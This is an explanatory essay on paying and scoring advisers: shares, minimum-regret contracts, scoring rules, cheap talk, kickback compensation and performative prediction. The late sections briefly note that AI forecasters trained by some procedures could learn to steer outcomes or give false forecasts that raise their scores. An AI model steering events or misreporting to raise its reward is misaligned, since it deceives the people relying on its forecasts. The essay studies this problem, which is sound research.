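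Her gain from the visit depends on the contract. With the 1,000 shares on sale, the visit raises her expected profit from $180 to 0.6 × $500 + 0.4 × $5, or $302, so she will go only if it costs her less than $122. Of that $122, $120 comes from knowing in advance whether A will deliver, and only $2 comes from switching to B if A will not. She would still gain the $120 if B had no chance of delivering, even though the visit could not then help the firm.

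A fixed share of the firm's result pays an adviser for research only to the extent that the research improves that result. Oesterheld and Conitzer report in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* that fixed shares are the only payments that reward the best recommendation without sometimes making useless research more attractive than useful research. However, fixed shares don't reward an accurate forecast of the result.

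### How large the share should be

If the visit would gain the firm $40,000, an adviser with a tenth of the result gets $4,000 from it. She will stay at home if the visit costs her $5,000. In effect, she counts her costs ten times as heavily as the firm would. A larger share fixes this but gives her more of the gain.

The right share depends on what research is available and what it costs, and the firm may not know either. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for the contract whose worst-case *regret* is smallest. Regret is the difference between what the firm earns and what it could have earned by ordering the best research itself and paying only the cost of that research. The adviser receives a share of the improvement over what the firm could expect without any research. In the factory example, regret would be as follows.

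| Cost of the visit | Regret with a 10% share | Regret with a 50% share | Regret with a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4,000 | $20,000 | $36,000 |
| $5,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 | $31,000 |
| $21,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 | $15,000 |
| Worst possible cost | $36,000 | $20,000 | $36,000 |

If the adviser's share is small, the worst case is a visit that the adviser skips because it costs slightly more than the share would pay. If the share is large, the worst case is a visit that costs the adviser nothing, because the firm pays far more than it needed to. The two worst-case losses are equal when the share is one half. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that giving a single adviser half the improvement limits regret to half the value of the best research, and that no other payment scheme has a lower limit.

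Half is a large share to pay, and it is that high because the principal is assumed to know so little. A firm that knew a visit could never cost more than $4,000 could offer a tenth. The guarantee weakens with several advisers. Each of n advisers gets a share of 1/(n + 1), and regret can reach n/(n + 1) of the research's value. Equal shares aren't always best. If two advisers can do the same research at the same cost, and every piece of it is either essential or redundant, the best contract gives one adviser 40 per cent and the other 20 per cent, which lowers the limit on regret from two-thirds to 60 per cent.

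### Rewarding effort from a limited budget

A principal who wants only a forecast of an event that nobody will influence can reward research with a proper score. Any such score rewards research if the principal multiplies it by a large enough sum, so the useful comparison is between scores with the same maximum payment. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, asked which score gives the adviser the most to gain from research when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum.

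Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and research costing $100 would move the adviser's probability to 0.6 or 0.4. If the principal pays her a maximum sum minus that sum times the squared error of her forecast, the research raises her expected pay by 1 per cent of the maximum. The maximum must be at least $10,000 for the extra pay to cover the cost of the research. If the principal instead pays the whole sum when the outcome she called more likely happens, and nothing otherwise, the research raises her chance of being paid from 0.5 to 0.6, and a maximum of $1,000 is enough.

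The curve for the cheaper contract is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the belief she held before the research. Li and colleagues proved that such a curve is optimal in their setting and that the quadratic score can fall arbitrarily far short of it. A V-shaped score is not strictly proper, but they note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper score makes it so. They found that the quadratic score does reasonably well if the principal doesn't know the adviser's starting belief.

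Motivating an adviser to do research takes a larger budget when the research often fails. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives the smallest sufficient budget as 2c/p, where c is the cost of the research and p is the probability that it reveals the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If c is $100 and p is one quarter, the budget is $800. The adviser gets $800 for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and $400 for saying that she doesn't know. Without research she expects $400 whether she guesses or admits ignorance. With research she expects 0.25 × $800 + 0.75 × $400, or $500, and the extra $100 just covers the cost of the research.

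Li and colleagues were trying to grade students who review one another's homework, after the quadratic score had given the reviewers too little reason to make an effort. They showed that when an assignment has many parts, averaging a separate score for each part can also reward effort poorly. It can be much better to let the reviewer choose, after doing the work, which part the teacher will grade.

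An adviser may also choose how much research to do. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg consider a weather forecaster who decides how many costly computer simulations to run before reporting. They compare proper scores by how precise a forecast each one encourages as the cost of a simulation approaches zero. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman derives different optimal scores for different ways of measuring error.

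A principal who asks for a recommendation can't use the V-shaped curve as it is, because its left arm slopes down. An adviser who could choose the supplier would earn as much by finding one certain to fail as one certain to succeed. Keeping only the rising arm would mean offering her a block of shares at a single price, and she would earn nothing for discovering that every supplier was poor.

### Advisers who dislike risk or cannot pay for losses

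Shares make the adviser's income uncertain. In the supplier example, she gains $420 if A delivers on time and loses $180 if it is late. If she dislikes risk, she will stop buying before the price of a share reaches 60 cents, and the firm will infer that she thinks on-time delivery is less likely than she actually does.

She may also recommend the wrong option. Suppose one project will earn $100,000 for certain and another has an even chance of earning $240,000 or nothing. A large company would prefer the second, which earns $20,000 more on average. An adviser who gets a tenth of the profit must choose between a certain $10,000 and an even chance of $24,000 or nothing, and she might well prefer the certain sum. A smaller share would reduce her risk, but also her reason to do any research. *Principal and expert agent* shows that moving the decision away from the best option can reduce the risk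 that a risk-averse adviser bears. So the principal may have to choose between accepting a worse decision and paying a higher fee.

Another difficulty is that many advisers can't pay losses or have contracts that protect them from losses. Economists call this protection *limited liability*. When the sums are small, a fixed fee easily solves the problem. The adviser could owe at most about $500 on the 1,000 shares, so a fixed fee of $500 covers any loss without changing her incentives.

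Protecting the adviser from losses is much harder with the minimum-regret contract. The firm expects $600,000 without research, so an adviser paid half the improvement receives $200,000 if the delivery is on time and owes $300,000 if it is late. A fixed fee of $300,000 would cover her losses, but the visit is worth only $40,000. If the firm forgave her losses instead, she would expect to earn $120,000 without making the visit, and her gain from making it would fall from $20,000 to $8,000.

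Bad news also gives her a reason to break the contract. If she visits A and learns that it will be late, the best she can recommend is B, which would leave her owing $250,000 on average. She would rather withdraw than report what she found. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge both problems but say neither arises if the principal can always walk away with a result of zero, whatever the research shows.

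Exempting the adviser from losses can also encourage her to gamble. Suppose she gets a tenth of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss. A project certain to earn $100,000 brings her $10,000. A project with equal chances of earning $300,000 and losing $200,000 brings her $15,000 on average, although it is worth only half as much to the company. Her pay is no longer linear in the result, so she has a reason to prefer risk.

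### Late results and outside interests

Some results take years to arrive. If the adviser pays for her shares at once but they pay out after five years, and she values money 10 per cent less for each year of delay, a share in A is worth about 35 cents to her instead of 60. She will buy about 350 shares, and the firm will underestimate A. Having her pay for the shares on the date they pay out corrects her forecast, but it does not restore her reason to do research, since she bears that cost now and collects the reward in five years. She may also prefer an option simply because it produces results sooner. Other events will also affect the result over such a long period. If they are equally likely to help or harm every option, they add to her risk but do not change which recommendation pays best on average.

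An adviser may also have a private interest in the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that if research is free and the adviser has no such interest, even a trillionth of the profit is enough to make her recommend the best option. But in the supplier example, she expects only $175 more for recommending A than for recommending B, so a larger payment from B would change her advice. A fixed share of 1 per cent of the $1 million would raise the difference to $5,000. The size of the share also limits the harm a bribe can do. An adviser with a 1 per cent share who accepts a $200 bribe will not recommend an option more than $20,000 worse for the firm, because her share of the loss would exceed the bribe.

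## Offsetting an adviser's own stake in the decision

Giving the adviser a share of the result can outweigh a small bribe, but offsetting a large outside interest takes a large share. If the principal knows how much the adviser would gain from each option, the principal can instead adjust the adviser's pay to cancel that gain. How much this helps the principal depends on what a biased adviser would reveal without pay.

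### What a biased adviser reveals for free

Suppose a town asks an engineer how high to build a flood wall. The right height is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cm. Only the engineer knows what it is, and he always wants the wall to be 5 cm higher than that. The town pays nothing for his advice and can't penalise him if it is wrong. Economists call such advice *cheap talk*.

An exact figure from the engineer isn't credible. As Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992) explain in *Strategic information transmission*, he would get his favourite wall by adding 5 cm to the truth if the town built whatever he reported. The town would expect this and stop taking his figure at face value.

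He can still say something useful. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions the adviser in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. This describes every *equilibrium*, meaning every situation in which each side is doing the best it can given what the other does. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

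The engineer's bias determines how wide the intervals must be. If the right height is on the border between two intervals, he must be indifferent between naming the lower and the upper one, or he would misreport heights close to the border. Since he wants a higher wall, each interval must be wider than the one below it by four times his bias, which is 20 cm here. Four intervals would take up at least 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 cm, so there can be at most three. They run from 0 to 13.3 cm, from 13.3 to 46.7 cm and from 46.7 to 100 cm, and the town builds to the middle of the one he names, which is 6.7, 30 or 73.3 cm. If the right height is 13.3 cm, for example, he would like 18.3 cm, which is equally far from 6.7 and 30 cm.

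The intervals are narrowest at the bottom because an engineer who wants a high wall is more believable when he recommends a low one. If his bias is 25 cm or more, not even two intervals are possible, so his advice is worthless.

Suppose an error costs the town $1 million times the square of the error in metres, so a wall 10 cm too high or too low costs $10,000. With no advice, the town would build to 50 cm and lose $83,300 on average. Three intervals reduce the average loss to about $15,900.

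### When full honesty costs too much

In *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, Krishna and Morgan (2008) ask what the principal should do if it can pay for the report but keeps the final decision. They assume that the payment can't depend on the truth, because a court might be unable to establish it even afterwards. The town can therefore base the fee on the height the engineer recommends, but not on whether he was right.

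The town can pay the engineer to be completely honest. Suppose he wants a wall 5 cm higher than the right one, and his losses in dollars grow with distance from that height just as the town's grow with distance from the right height. If the town believes his report, exaggerating slightly is worth $1,000 per centimetre to him. The fee therefore has to fall by $1,000 for every centimetre he adds, from $100,000 for a report of 0 cm to nothing for a report of 100 cm. He then has no reason to exaggerate, and the town always builds the right wall, but it pays him $50,000 on average to avoid a loss of $15,900.

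Krishna and Morgan proved that paying for full honesty is never the best choice, for a much wider class of preferences than the one in this example. This is because the fee at each height depends on the fee at the height above it. If the town wants an exact report at 90 cm, it must pay the engineer enough to stop him claiming 91 cm, and then pay him still more at 89 cm to stop him claiming 90 cm. Paying for honesty about high walls therefore raises the fee for honesty about every lower one. A town that accepts a vague answer near the top loses a little accuracy there but saves money at every other height.

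Krishna and Morgan's 2004 working paper gives a formula for the best contract in cases like the flood wall. With a bias of 5 cm, the town should pay for an exact report only when the right height is below about 23 cm. The fee falls from about $24,800 for a report of 0 cm to about $2,000 for one of 23 cm. Above that height, the town pays nothing and the engineer again names one of three intervals. The town's average cost is about $12,500, including about $3,100 in fees, compared with $15,900 when the advice is unpaid. In this setting, the best contract pays for exact reports at most a quarter of the time and never pays for vague ones.

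Letting the engineer decide would be cheaper still, because he would always build 5 cm too high, which costs the town only $2,500. Krishna and Morgan calculate that handing over the decision beats the best contract until the bias reaches about 24 cm. However, the town must commit to not overruling him, and it will be tempted to overrule him because once he names a height, it knows the right one is 5 cm lower. If the town can commit to both the height and the fee, its best contract lets him choose any height up to 95 cm and pays him only when the right height is below 5 cm, in return for a wall somewhat lower than he would like.

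Paying for advice helps most when the adviser's bias is moderate, because a slightly biased adviser reveals a lot for free and a very biased one charges too much. If the town keeps the final say, paying is pointless once the bias reaches 50 cm.

### Cancelling a kickback

The town had to use payments to get an honest figure from the engineer without ever checking it. Boutilier considers a principal who can check the adviser's report, such as a mayor who will see whether it rains. She can pay her forecaster a proper score, so she only has to offset his interest in the banquet hall.

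Suppose again that she hires the hall if the reported chance of rain exceeds 0.5, and that the forecaster's kickback is worth 0.04 on the scale of the Brier score, or $40 under the $1,000 contract. If he believes that the chance of rain is p, and p is below one half, the cheapest lie that gets the hall hired is a report just above 0.5. It costs him (0.5 − p)² on average, so he lies if

(0.5 − p)² < 0.04, that is, if p > 0.3.

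A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.4 gives up $10 to gain $40 by overstating it. One who believes it is 0.2 would have to give up $90 for the same gain, so he tells the truth and the ceremony goes ahead in the park. A forecaster with any belief between 0.3 and 0.5 tells the mayor "slightly more likely than not".

She can restore his incentive to be honest by paying him an extra $40 whenever she chooses the park. He then gets $40 wherever she holds the ceremony, either from her or from the hall's owner, and the rest of his pay depends only on the accuracy of his forecast.

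Boutilier calls such a payment a *compensation rule* and proved that every rule that makes honesty the best policy has the same structure. The principal takes a proper score and subtracts whatever the adviser gains from the decision actually taken:

payment = proper score − adviser's stake in the chosen decision.

The payment is a proper score minus the adviser's stake, so her total income, including the stake, equals the proper score. Only rules of this kind work, because her total income has to behave like a proper score. In the mayor's case, paying the adviser $40 if the park is chosen is the same as raising her fixed fee by $40 and subtracting $40 if the hall is chosen.

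The adviser's stake may depend on the outcome as well as the decision. In Boutilier's 2012 version of the paper, a company's head of strategy is deciding whether to fund a new product and asks a division head how likely it is to sell well. Suppose that developing the product is worth $6,000 in influence to the division head if demand is high, and costs her $2,000 if it is low. If the company goes ahead, it should subtract $6,000 from her score when demand is high and add $2,000 when it is low. But the model assumes that everyone sees the outcome whatever the principal decides. To avoid the recruiter's problem, the company therefore needs some way to find out how well an abandoned product would have sold, perhaps from a rival's sales.

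The adviser doesn't need to know the decision rule in advance. The mayor can announce the score and promise to correct for whatever venue she ends up choosing, as long as the forecaster can verify the choice afterwards. Boutilier shows that keeping the threshold secret reduces the forecaster's incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, so the mayor can't rely on secrecy to get an honest report while paying an ordinary score and saving the $40. Suppose the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Each extra percentage point he reports within that range makes the hall 5 points more likely, which is worth $2 to him. He does best to report 0.1 more than he believes, up to a maximum of 0.6. A forecaster who believes 0.32 no longer gains by lying, but one who believes 0.55 now reports 0.6, although he would have been honest if he had known the threshold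 was 0.5.

The mayor could also change the decision rule instead of the pay. If she required a reported chance above 0.7 before hiring the hall, the forecaster would report one exactly when he believed the chance was above 0.5. She would book the right venue, but he would report the same number for every belief between 0.5 and 0.7.

### Whether the adviser will take part

A payment rule that makes honesty the adviser's best choice can still leave him worse off than if he had said nothing. Suppose the mayor cuts the fixed fee from $1,000 to $250 and subtracts $40 for the hall instead of adding $40 for the park. The forecaster's incentive to be honest is unchanged, but if he believes the chance of rain is 0.6, he expects to lose $30 on average ($250 − $240 − $40 = −$30). Boutilier's *weak participation* condition rules this out by requiring that an honest adviser's average payment never be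 negative.

Even that may not be enough. At a belief of 0.4, the same forecaster expects $10 from the mayor and no kickback, because the ceremony will be in the park. If he thinks the mayor would hire the hall without a forecast, he would rather keep quiet and collect the $40 kickback. *Strong participation* requires that an honest adviser's payment and stake together are worth at least as much, on average, as his stake in the decision he likes best. Adding $40 to the fixed fee of $250 when the mayor chooses the park just meets this condition. The forecaster's total expected income is then lowest at a belief of 0.5, where it is exactly $40.

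The mayor could satisfy strong participation more cheaply by dropping the Brier score and paying only the $40 for the park. Boutilier shows that no rule that meets this condition pays less for any report than one that only makes up the difference between what the adviser's favourite decision and the actual one are worth to him. But the forecaster would then earn $40 whatever he said, so he would have no reason to prefer telling the truth to lying.

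### When the principal knows the stake only roughly

The mayor may misjudge the size of the kickback. If she pays $40 for the park and the kickback is really $50, the hall is still worth $10 more to the forecaster. That is 0.01 on the Brier scale, so he will lie if (0.5 − p)² is less than 0.01, which happens when his belief p is between 0.4 and 0.5. If the kickback is really $30, the park is worth $10 more to him, and he will report 0.5 when his belief is between 0.5 and 0.6. In both cases he misreports only beliefs within 0.1 of the threshold.

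Boutilier extends this reasoning to any number of decisions and outcomes. Suppose the principal knows a range, no wider than δ, for each of the adviser's stakes and picks an estimate from each range. The adviser can then gain at most 2δ by lying, because the principal might underestimate by δ the stake in the decision the lie leads to and overestimate by δ the stake in the decision an honest report would lead to. If the principal always picks the same point in each range, such as the middle, the two errors total at most δ, so the adviser can gain at most δ.

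The limit on the gain also limits the size of the lie. Let m be the smallest curvature of the convex curve behind the score, measured by its second derivative, which is 2 for the Brier score. A lie that moves the forecast by d costs the adviser at least md²/2. She won't pay more than she can gain, so when the principal uses midpoints

d ≤ √(2δ/m).

Suppose the mayor knows only that the hall is worth between $30 and $50 to the forecaster, and can likewise place the park's value to him only within a $20 range. Then δ is 0.02 and no lie can exceed about 0.14. If she knows the park's value exactly, her error is at most 0.01 and the limit falls back to 0.1.

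These lies also do limited damage, because the adviser is most tempted where the principal has least to lose. At the threshold, the mayor doesn't mind which venue she uses. Suppose that rain on an outdoor ceremony and a hall hired on a dry day would each cost her $5,000. If the true chance of rain is 0.4, the hall costs her $3,000 on average and the park $2,000, so a lie that makes her hire the hall costs her $1,000. At 0.49, it costs her only $100. Boutilier's general bound similarly multiplies the largest possible lie by the rate at which the loss from a wrong decision grows as beliefs move away from the threshold.

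### Why curvature near the threshold matters

A mayor who would rather not mention the kickback can instead increase the contract's payments. If she multiplies them all by four, a lie lowers the forecaster's expected payment by 4(0.5 − p)², so he lies for an uncompensated kickback of 0.04 only if he believes the chance p is between 0.4 and 0.5. This halves the range of beliefs he misreports, but the contract now pays up to $4,000. To confine his lies to beliefs within 0.01 of the threshold, she would have to multiply the original payments by 400 and be ready to pay $400,000, whereas compensating him for the kickback would cost her $40.

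Most of that extra money is wasted, because the larger contract also penalises a forecaster who says 0.1 when he believes 0.2, even though the mayor would use the park either way. Boutilier points out that the score needs to penalise lies heavily only near the beliefs at which the principal changes her decision, so the curve that generates the score should bend most sharply there.

For instance, the mayor could keep the original $1,000 contract and add a $150 bonus if the forecast is on the right side of 0.5. This puts a kink in the curve at 0.5. A forecaster who believes 0.4 and reports just over 0.5 loses $10 of his expected Brier payment, as before, and his chance of the bonus falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which costs him another $30 on average. The total loss of $40 exactly cancels the kickback, so the bonus protects the mayor just as much as quadrupling the contract would.

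The table compares the contracts. The last column assumes that all beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

| Contract | Kickback | Beliefs misreported | Largest possible payment | Mayor's average loss from lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | $40 | 0.3 to 0.5 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Brier score times four | $40 | 0.4 to 0.5 | $4,000 | $50 |
| Brier score plus $150 bonus | $40 | 0.4 to 0.5 | $1,150 | $50 |
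| Brier score plus $40 for the park | $40 | none | $1,040 | $0 |
| Brier score plus $40 for the park | $50 | 0.4 to 0.5 | $1,040 | $50 |

With more than two options there are several thresholds, and the score can curve more at some than at others. If the mayor could also put up a tent in the park, a lie that moved her from the park to the tent might do little harm, while one that moved her from the tent to the hall could do a lot, so the score should curve more sharply at the second threshold. Boutilier suggests choosing the curve by computer, balancing the principal's worst loss against the expected payment, but he leaves the practical design to later work. He proves theorems but doesn't test them on real advisers.

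### Paying people for their conflicts of interest

A mayor who announced that she was paying her forecaster $40 to make up for a lost kickback would have to justify the payment, and many people would tell her to find another forecaster. Boutilier responds that principals often have to rely on people with a stake in the decision, especially inside organisations, where the person who knows most about a product usually works in the division that would make it. A principal also can't be sure that a replacement has no interests of their own.

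Customers may already be paying for such conflicts without noticing. According to *How (not) to Pay for Advice*, people who buy mortgages, life insurance or investments commonly pay for advice only indirectly, through the commissions and "kickbacks" that product providers give the adviser. A compensation rule would at least put that money towards making the adviser neutral.

Compensation is worth paying when the stake is small compared with what the principal could lose. If all beliefs are equally likely, the mayor chooses the park half the time, so the compensation costs her $20 on average and saves her $200. If a wrong choice of venue cost her $500 instead of $5,000, the compensation would save her only $20, and she would gain nothing overall by paying it. Boutilier adds two other favourable cases. Advisers whose interests already match the principal's need little or no compensation, and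 managers can require a forecast from employees even if the employees lose by giving it. He also suggests that a principal might benefit from giving up an option. The mayor could rule out this hall and use one whose owner isn't related to the forecaster, even if it costs slightly more.

Compensation becomes more expensive with several advisers. When neutral forecasters take turns revising a public forecast, each in effect pays the one before, so the principal pays only the last. Forecasters with a stake in the decision may refuse to take part on those terms, because the revision that earns them a score may also lead the principal away from the decision they want, so the principal has to subsidise each of them. Boutilier finds no way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters, even if they all have the same interests.

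### Invented and changing stakes

The mayor has to find out about the kickback, and asking the forecaster is risky. Suppose he has no connection with the hall but claims that hiring it would be worth $40 to him. She agrees to pay him $40 if she chooses the park, which gives him a real interest in the park. If he believes the chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7, he will report 0.5 to collect the money, so the payment meant to remove a bias has created one.

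If the mayor instead took the claimed amount off the forecaster's fee whenever she hired the hall, he would have no reason to invent a kickback, but he would hide a real one. Adding half the amount for the park and taking half off for the hall doesn't help either, because he would overstate his stake if he expected a dry day and understate it if he expected rain. Boutilier reports preliminary results, obtained with Tuomas Sandholm, suggesting that a principal who always takes the best decision can't in general get an adviser to reveal both the forecast and the stake truthfully.

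The principal therefore needs evidence about the stake from other sources, such as share registers, budgets, family connections or legally required disclosures of conflicts of interest. Boutilier argues that organisations normally have rough knowledge of these stakes, and that it would be "unheard of" for a head of strategy to have no idea what a project is worth to the division proposing it. His bounds can also be used to work out how much to spend on learning more. If all beliefs are equally likely, each $10 of error about the kickback costs the mayor $50 on average, so she shouldn't pay an investigator more than $50 to correct an error of that size.

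A kickback is also harder to offset than a family tie or a departmental budget because someone else chooses its size. Once the mayor compensates the forecaster, the hall's owner gets nothing for his $40. He could stop paying, in which case the mayor's compensation would become a $40 reward for choosing the park. Or he could offer $80, and the forecaster would again lie about every belief between 0.3 and 0.5. The mayor's estimate was correct when she wrote the contract, but the contract gave the owner a reason to change the kickback.

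## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

The mayor's forecaster could influence where she held the ceremony, but he couldn't make it rain. Other forecasts change the event itself. Suppose a ministry asks an adviser how likely a region's petrol stations are to run dry next week, and publishes her answer. Drivers fill their tanks when a shortage looks likely, which makes a shortage more likely. If she reports r, the chance of a shortage becomes

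f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r.

The probability of a shortage is 0.3 if the adviser reports 0 and 0.8 if she reports 1. She knows how her report affects this probability, but the ministry doesn't. She has no stake in the shortage, and everyone will see whether it happens. Researchers call the study of forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict *performative prediction*.

A *self-consistent* forecast is one that is still correct after people have reacted to it. The only such forecast here is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If she reported 0.5, the chance would be 0.55. The ministry would like to hear 0.6, but under the Brier score her average pay is

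−f(r)(1 − r)² − (1 − f(r))r² = 0.1r − 0.3,

which is highest when r = 1. Under the $1,000 contract she expects $760 for the self-consistent forecast and $800 for announcing a certain shortage.

### A false report and a steered world

Her best-paid report has two faults. It is false, because the chance of a shortage is 0.8 and she said 1. It also raises that chance from 0.6 to 0.8. Both pay because the chance p in the earlier formula for the average Brier score is now f(r):

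−f(r)(1 − f(r)) − (f(r) − r)².

Her report now affects the first term as well as the second. If she reports 1 instead of 0.6, she loses 0.04 for the error but gains 0.08 because a shortage with probability 0.8 is easier to predict than one with probability 0.6.

Either fault can occur without the other. If the ministry paid her only when there was no shortage, she would report 0. The chance of a shortage would fall to 0.3, which the ministry would welcome, but her report would be false. If several forecasts are self-consistent, an adviser can steer events without saying anything false.

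### How far the best-paid report can stray

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every strictly proper score can pay an adviser more for a false forecast than for a self-consistent one, even when only one self-consistent forecast exists. Their argument uses the convex curve that gives the expected score of each forecast when it is correct. If every forecast made itself come true, the adviser would choose the one where the curve is highest. If her influence were slightly weaker, that forecast would be slightly false but would still pay more than the self-consistent one.

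They also found a limit on the error. Let G be the curve behind the score. A small increase in r changes both the accuracy of the report and the chance of the event. If the best-paid report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two effects on her pay must cancel, so

r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r)/G″(r).

For the Brier score, G′(r)/G″(r) is r − ½, so the error is at most half the slope of f, which measures how far the event's chance moves for each unit change in the forecast. If the best-paid report is 0 or 1, the formula gives an upper limit instead of the exact error. In the petrol example, the limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2. The report's distance from the self-consistent forecast can be larger. In this example it is 0.4, and the limit is 0.5.

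Weaker influence does much less harm. If the slope were 0.2 and the self-consistent forecast were still 0.6, she would report about 0.63, and the chance of a shortage would be about 0.61.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated rules for how the forecast changed the probabilities. They abandoned 52 runs that took too long. In the other 948, the best-paid forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities, roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. It was on average 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast. Sizeable errors were common under these randomly chosen rules, but the simulations don't measure how strongly real forecasts influence events.

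### Better scores for two outcomes, but not for three

The ministry can keep the error small by choosing a curve for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. With an exponential curve, G′(r) = e^(Kr), this ratio is 1/K, so the error is at most the slope of f divided by K. Oesterheld and colleagues used exponential curves to prove that, with two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a principal can make the error as small as it likes.

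The table shows several scores applied to the petrol example. Its last column compares the penalty for the same small lie at two beliefs, when the forecast does not influence the event.

| Score | Best-paid report | Resulting chance of a shortage | Cost of a small lie at a belief of 0.75, relative to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 0.80 | the same |
| Logarithmic | 0.82 | 0.71 | the same |
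| Exponential, K = 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | about 150 times |
| Exponential, K = 50 | 0.62 | 0.61 | about 72 billion times |

With K = 50, the adviser has almost no reason to be careful about events she thinks unlikely. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every score with a similarly tight limit on the error has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the principal demands more accuracy. They warn that an AI model trained with such a score might predict well in one part of the range and badly in another.

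With three outcomes, such as no shortage, a local shortage and a national one, even this solution no longer works. A forecast is now a point in a triangle, and the curve becomes a surface above the triangle. The adviser can move her forecast sideways along a contour of that surface, where a small misreport costs her very little. For any proper score, the public could react in some way that makes this sideways move raise her average payment. The smallest error a principal can guarantee is therefore roughly proportional to the forecast's influence when that influence is small. This is a worst-case result, and a principal who knew more about how people react might be able to design a better score. Setting advisers against each other in a zero-sum contest is another possible remedy.

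### Advisers who ignore their own influence

So far the adviser has taken her influence into account when choosing a report. Suppose instead that she treats the chance of a shortage as fixed and tries only to match it. If she first reports 1, she finds that the chance is 0.8, so next time she reports 0.8. That makes the chance 0.7, so her next reports are 0.7, 0.65 and so on, approaching 0.6.

A forecast is *performatively stable* if the adviser would keep it when treating the resulting probabilities as fixed. Under a strictly proper score, this is the same as being self-consistent. Repeatedly correcting a forecast leads to a stable one whenever the slope of f is between −1 and 1, but can fail if people react more strongly. For example, if a report of r made the chance of a shortage 1 − r, an adviser who started at 0.8 would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

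For an AI forecaster, the training procedure can determine which behaviour results. Oesterheld and colleagues compare several procedures mathematically, without training any models. In one, the model publishes a forecast, the developer records what happens, and the training program adjusts the forecast towards that outcome. The program treats the outcome as given, so under the Brier score the average adjustment is proportional to

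2(f(r) − r) = 0.6 − r.

This pushes the forecast towards 0.6 from either side. In another procedure, the program tries different forecasts and reinforces those that earn higher scores, so it also rewards the effect of the forecast on the event. The average adjustment is proportional to the slope of the average score, which is 0.1 at every r, so the forecast rises to 1. A program that learns the average score of every possible forecast and picks the one with the highest average would also choose 1.

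A developer can bring steering back by accident if she tries many versions of the first procedure and keeps the one with the highest total score, since she may select one that steers. Testing several models on outcomes that followed one model's forecasts rewards accuracy. If she instead lets each model publish its own forecasts and compares their scores, she also rewards steering. Oesterheld and colleagues add that training may never settle on a forecast, and that on new questions a model may pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

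Spreading influence among many forecasters also helps. Suppose the ministry publishes a weighted average of their forecasts and pays each forecaster according to her Brier score. A forecaster with 1 per cent of the weight can barely move the chance of a shortage, and in equilibrium her error is at most 0.0025. But if one forecaster has most of the weight, the published average can still be badly wrong.

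### Fines for misreporting

A principal who can investigate the adviser might fine her for lying. Chan (2022) studies this in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, with an adviser who knows the chance p that an event would have had without her influence. In his "drift" model, her report r moves the chance towards r, making it αr + (1 − α)p. In the petrol example, α = 0.5 and p = 0.6.

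Suppose the ministry keeps the $1,000 Brier contract and adds an audit, with a fine if the adviser fails. Her probability of failing is the squared difference between her report and 0.6. Her best report is still 1 if the fine is $125 or less, but it falls to 0.65 if the fine is $1,000 and to 0.61 if it is $5,000.

No fine is large enough to make her report exactly 0.6. Reporting 0.61 instead of 0.60 raises her expected score by $1 but gives her only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing the audit, so a $1,000 fine costs her 10 cents on average. A larger fine makes the most profitable lie smaller but doesn't remove it. Chan proved that this holds for every strictly proper score unless p is 0, ½ or 1.

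Chan proposes not scoring the forecast. If the ministry pays her a flat fee but still fines her if she fails the audit, her report affects only her chance of failing, so she reports 0.6. The fine is then her only incentive to report truthfully, and the ministry must be able to find out what p was. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one, that experts may need a reason to research p, and that it is unclear how to fine an AI system.

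Chan's standard of honesty can also conflict with self-consistency. In a second model, "reversion", extreme forecasts push the chance towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win don't bother to vote. Suppose the candidate would win with probability 0.9 without a published forecast. The flat fee and fine lead the adviser to report 0.9, but under Chan's formula publishing 0.9 lowers the chance to about 0.64. The self-consistent forecast is about 0.78. An auditor who wanted forecasts to be correct after publication would have to fine her for departing from 0.78 instead.

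### Forecasting what would happen after each action

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Suppose the ministry limits how much petrol each driver can buy if the forecast probability of a shortage is above one half. The limit always prevents a shortage, and without it a shortage always occurs. Any forecast above one half is then wrong because the limit prevents the shortage, and any other forecast is wrong because a shortage is certain.

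The adviser can avoid this problem by making a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate probability for each action. She says that the chance of a shortage is 0 with the limit and 1 without it, and both statements are true whatever the ministry does. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the actions it lists and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. If the principal knows only which factors influence which others, these conditions are also necessary for the guarantee.

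They fail if drivers read the forecast and rush to fill their tanks. The adviser could then include this reaction in the forecast, for example by giving the chance of a shortage if the limit is in place and petrol sales rise by a fifth. Boeken and colleagues concede that it may be hard to justify assuming that a forecast affects the outcome in no other way.

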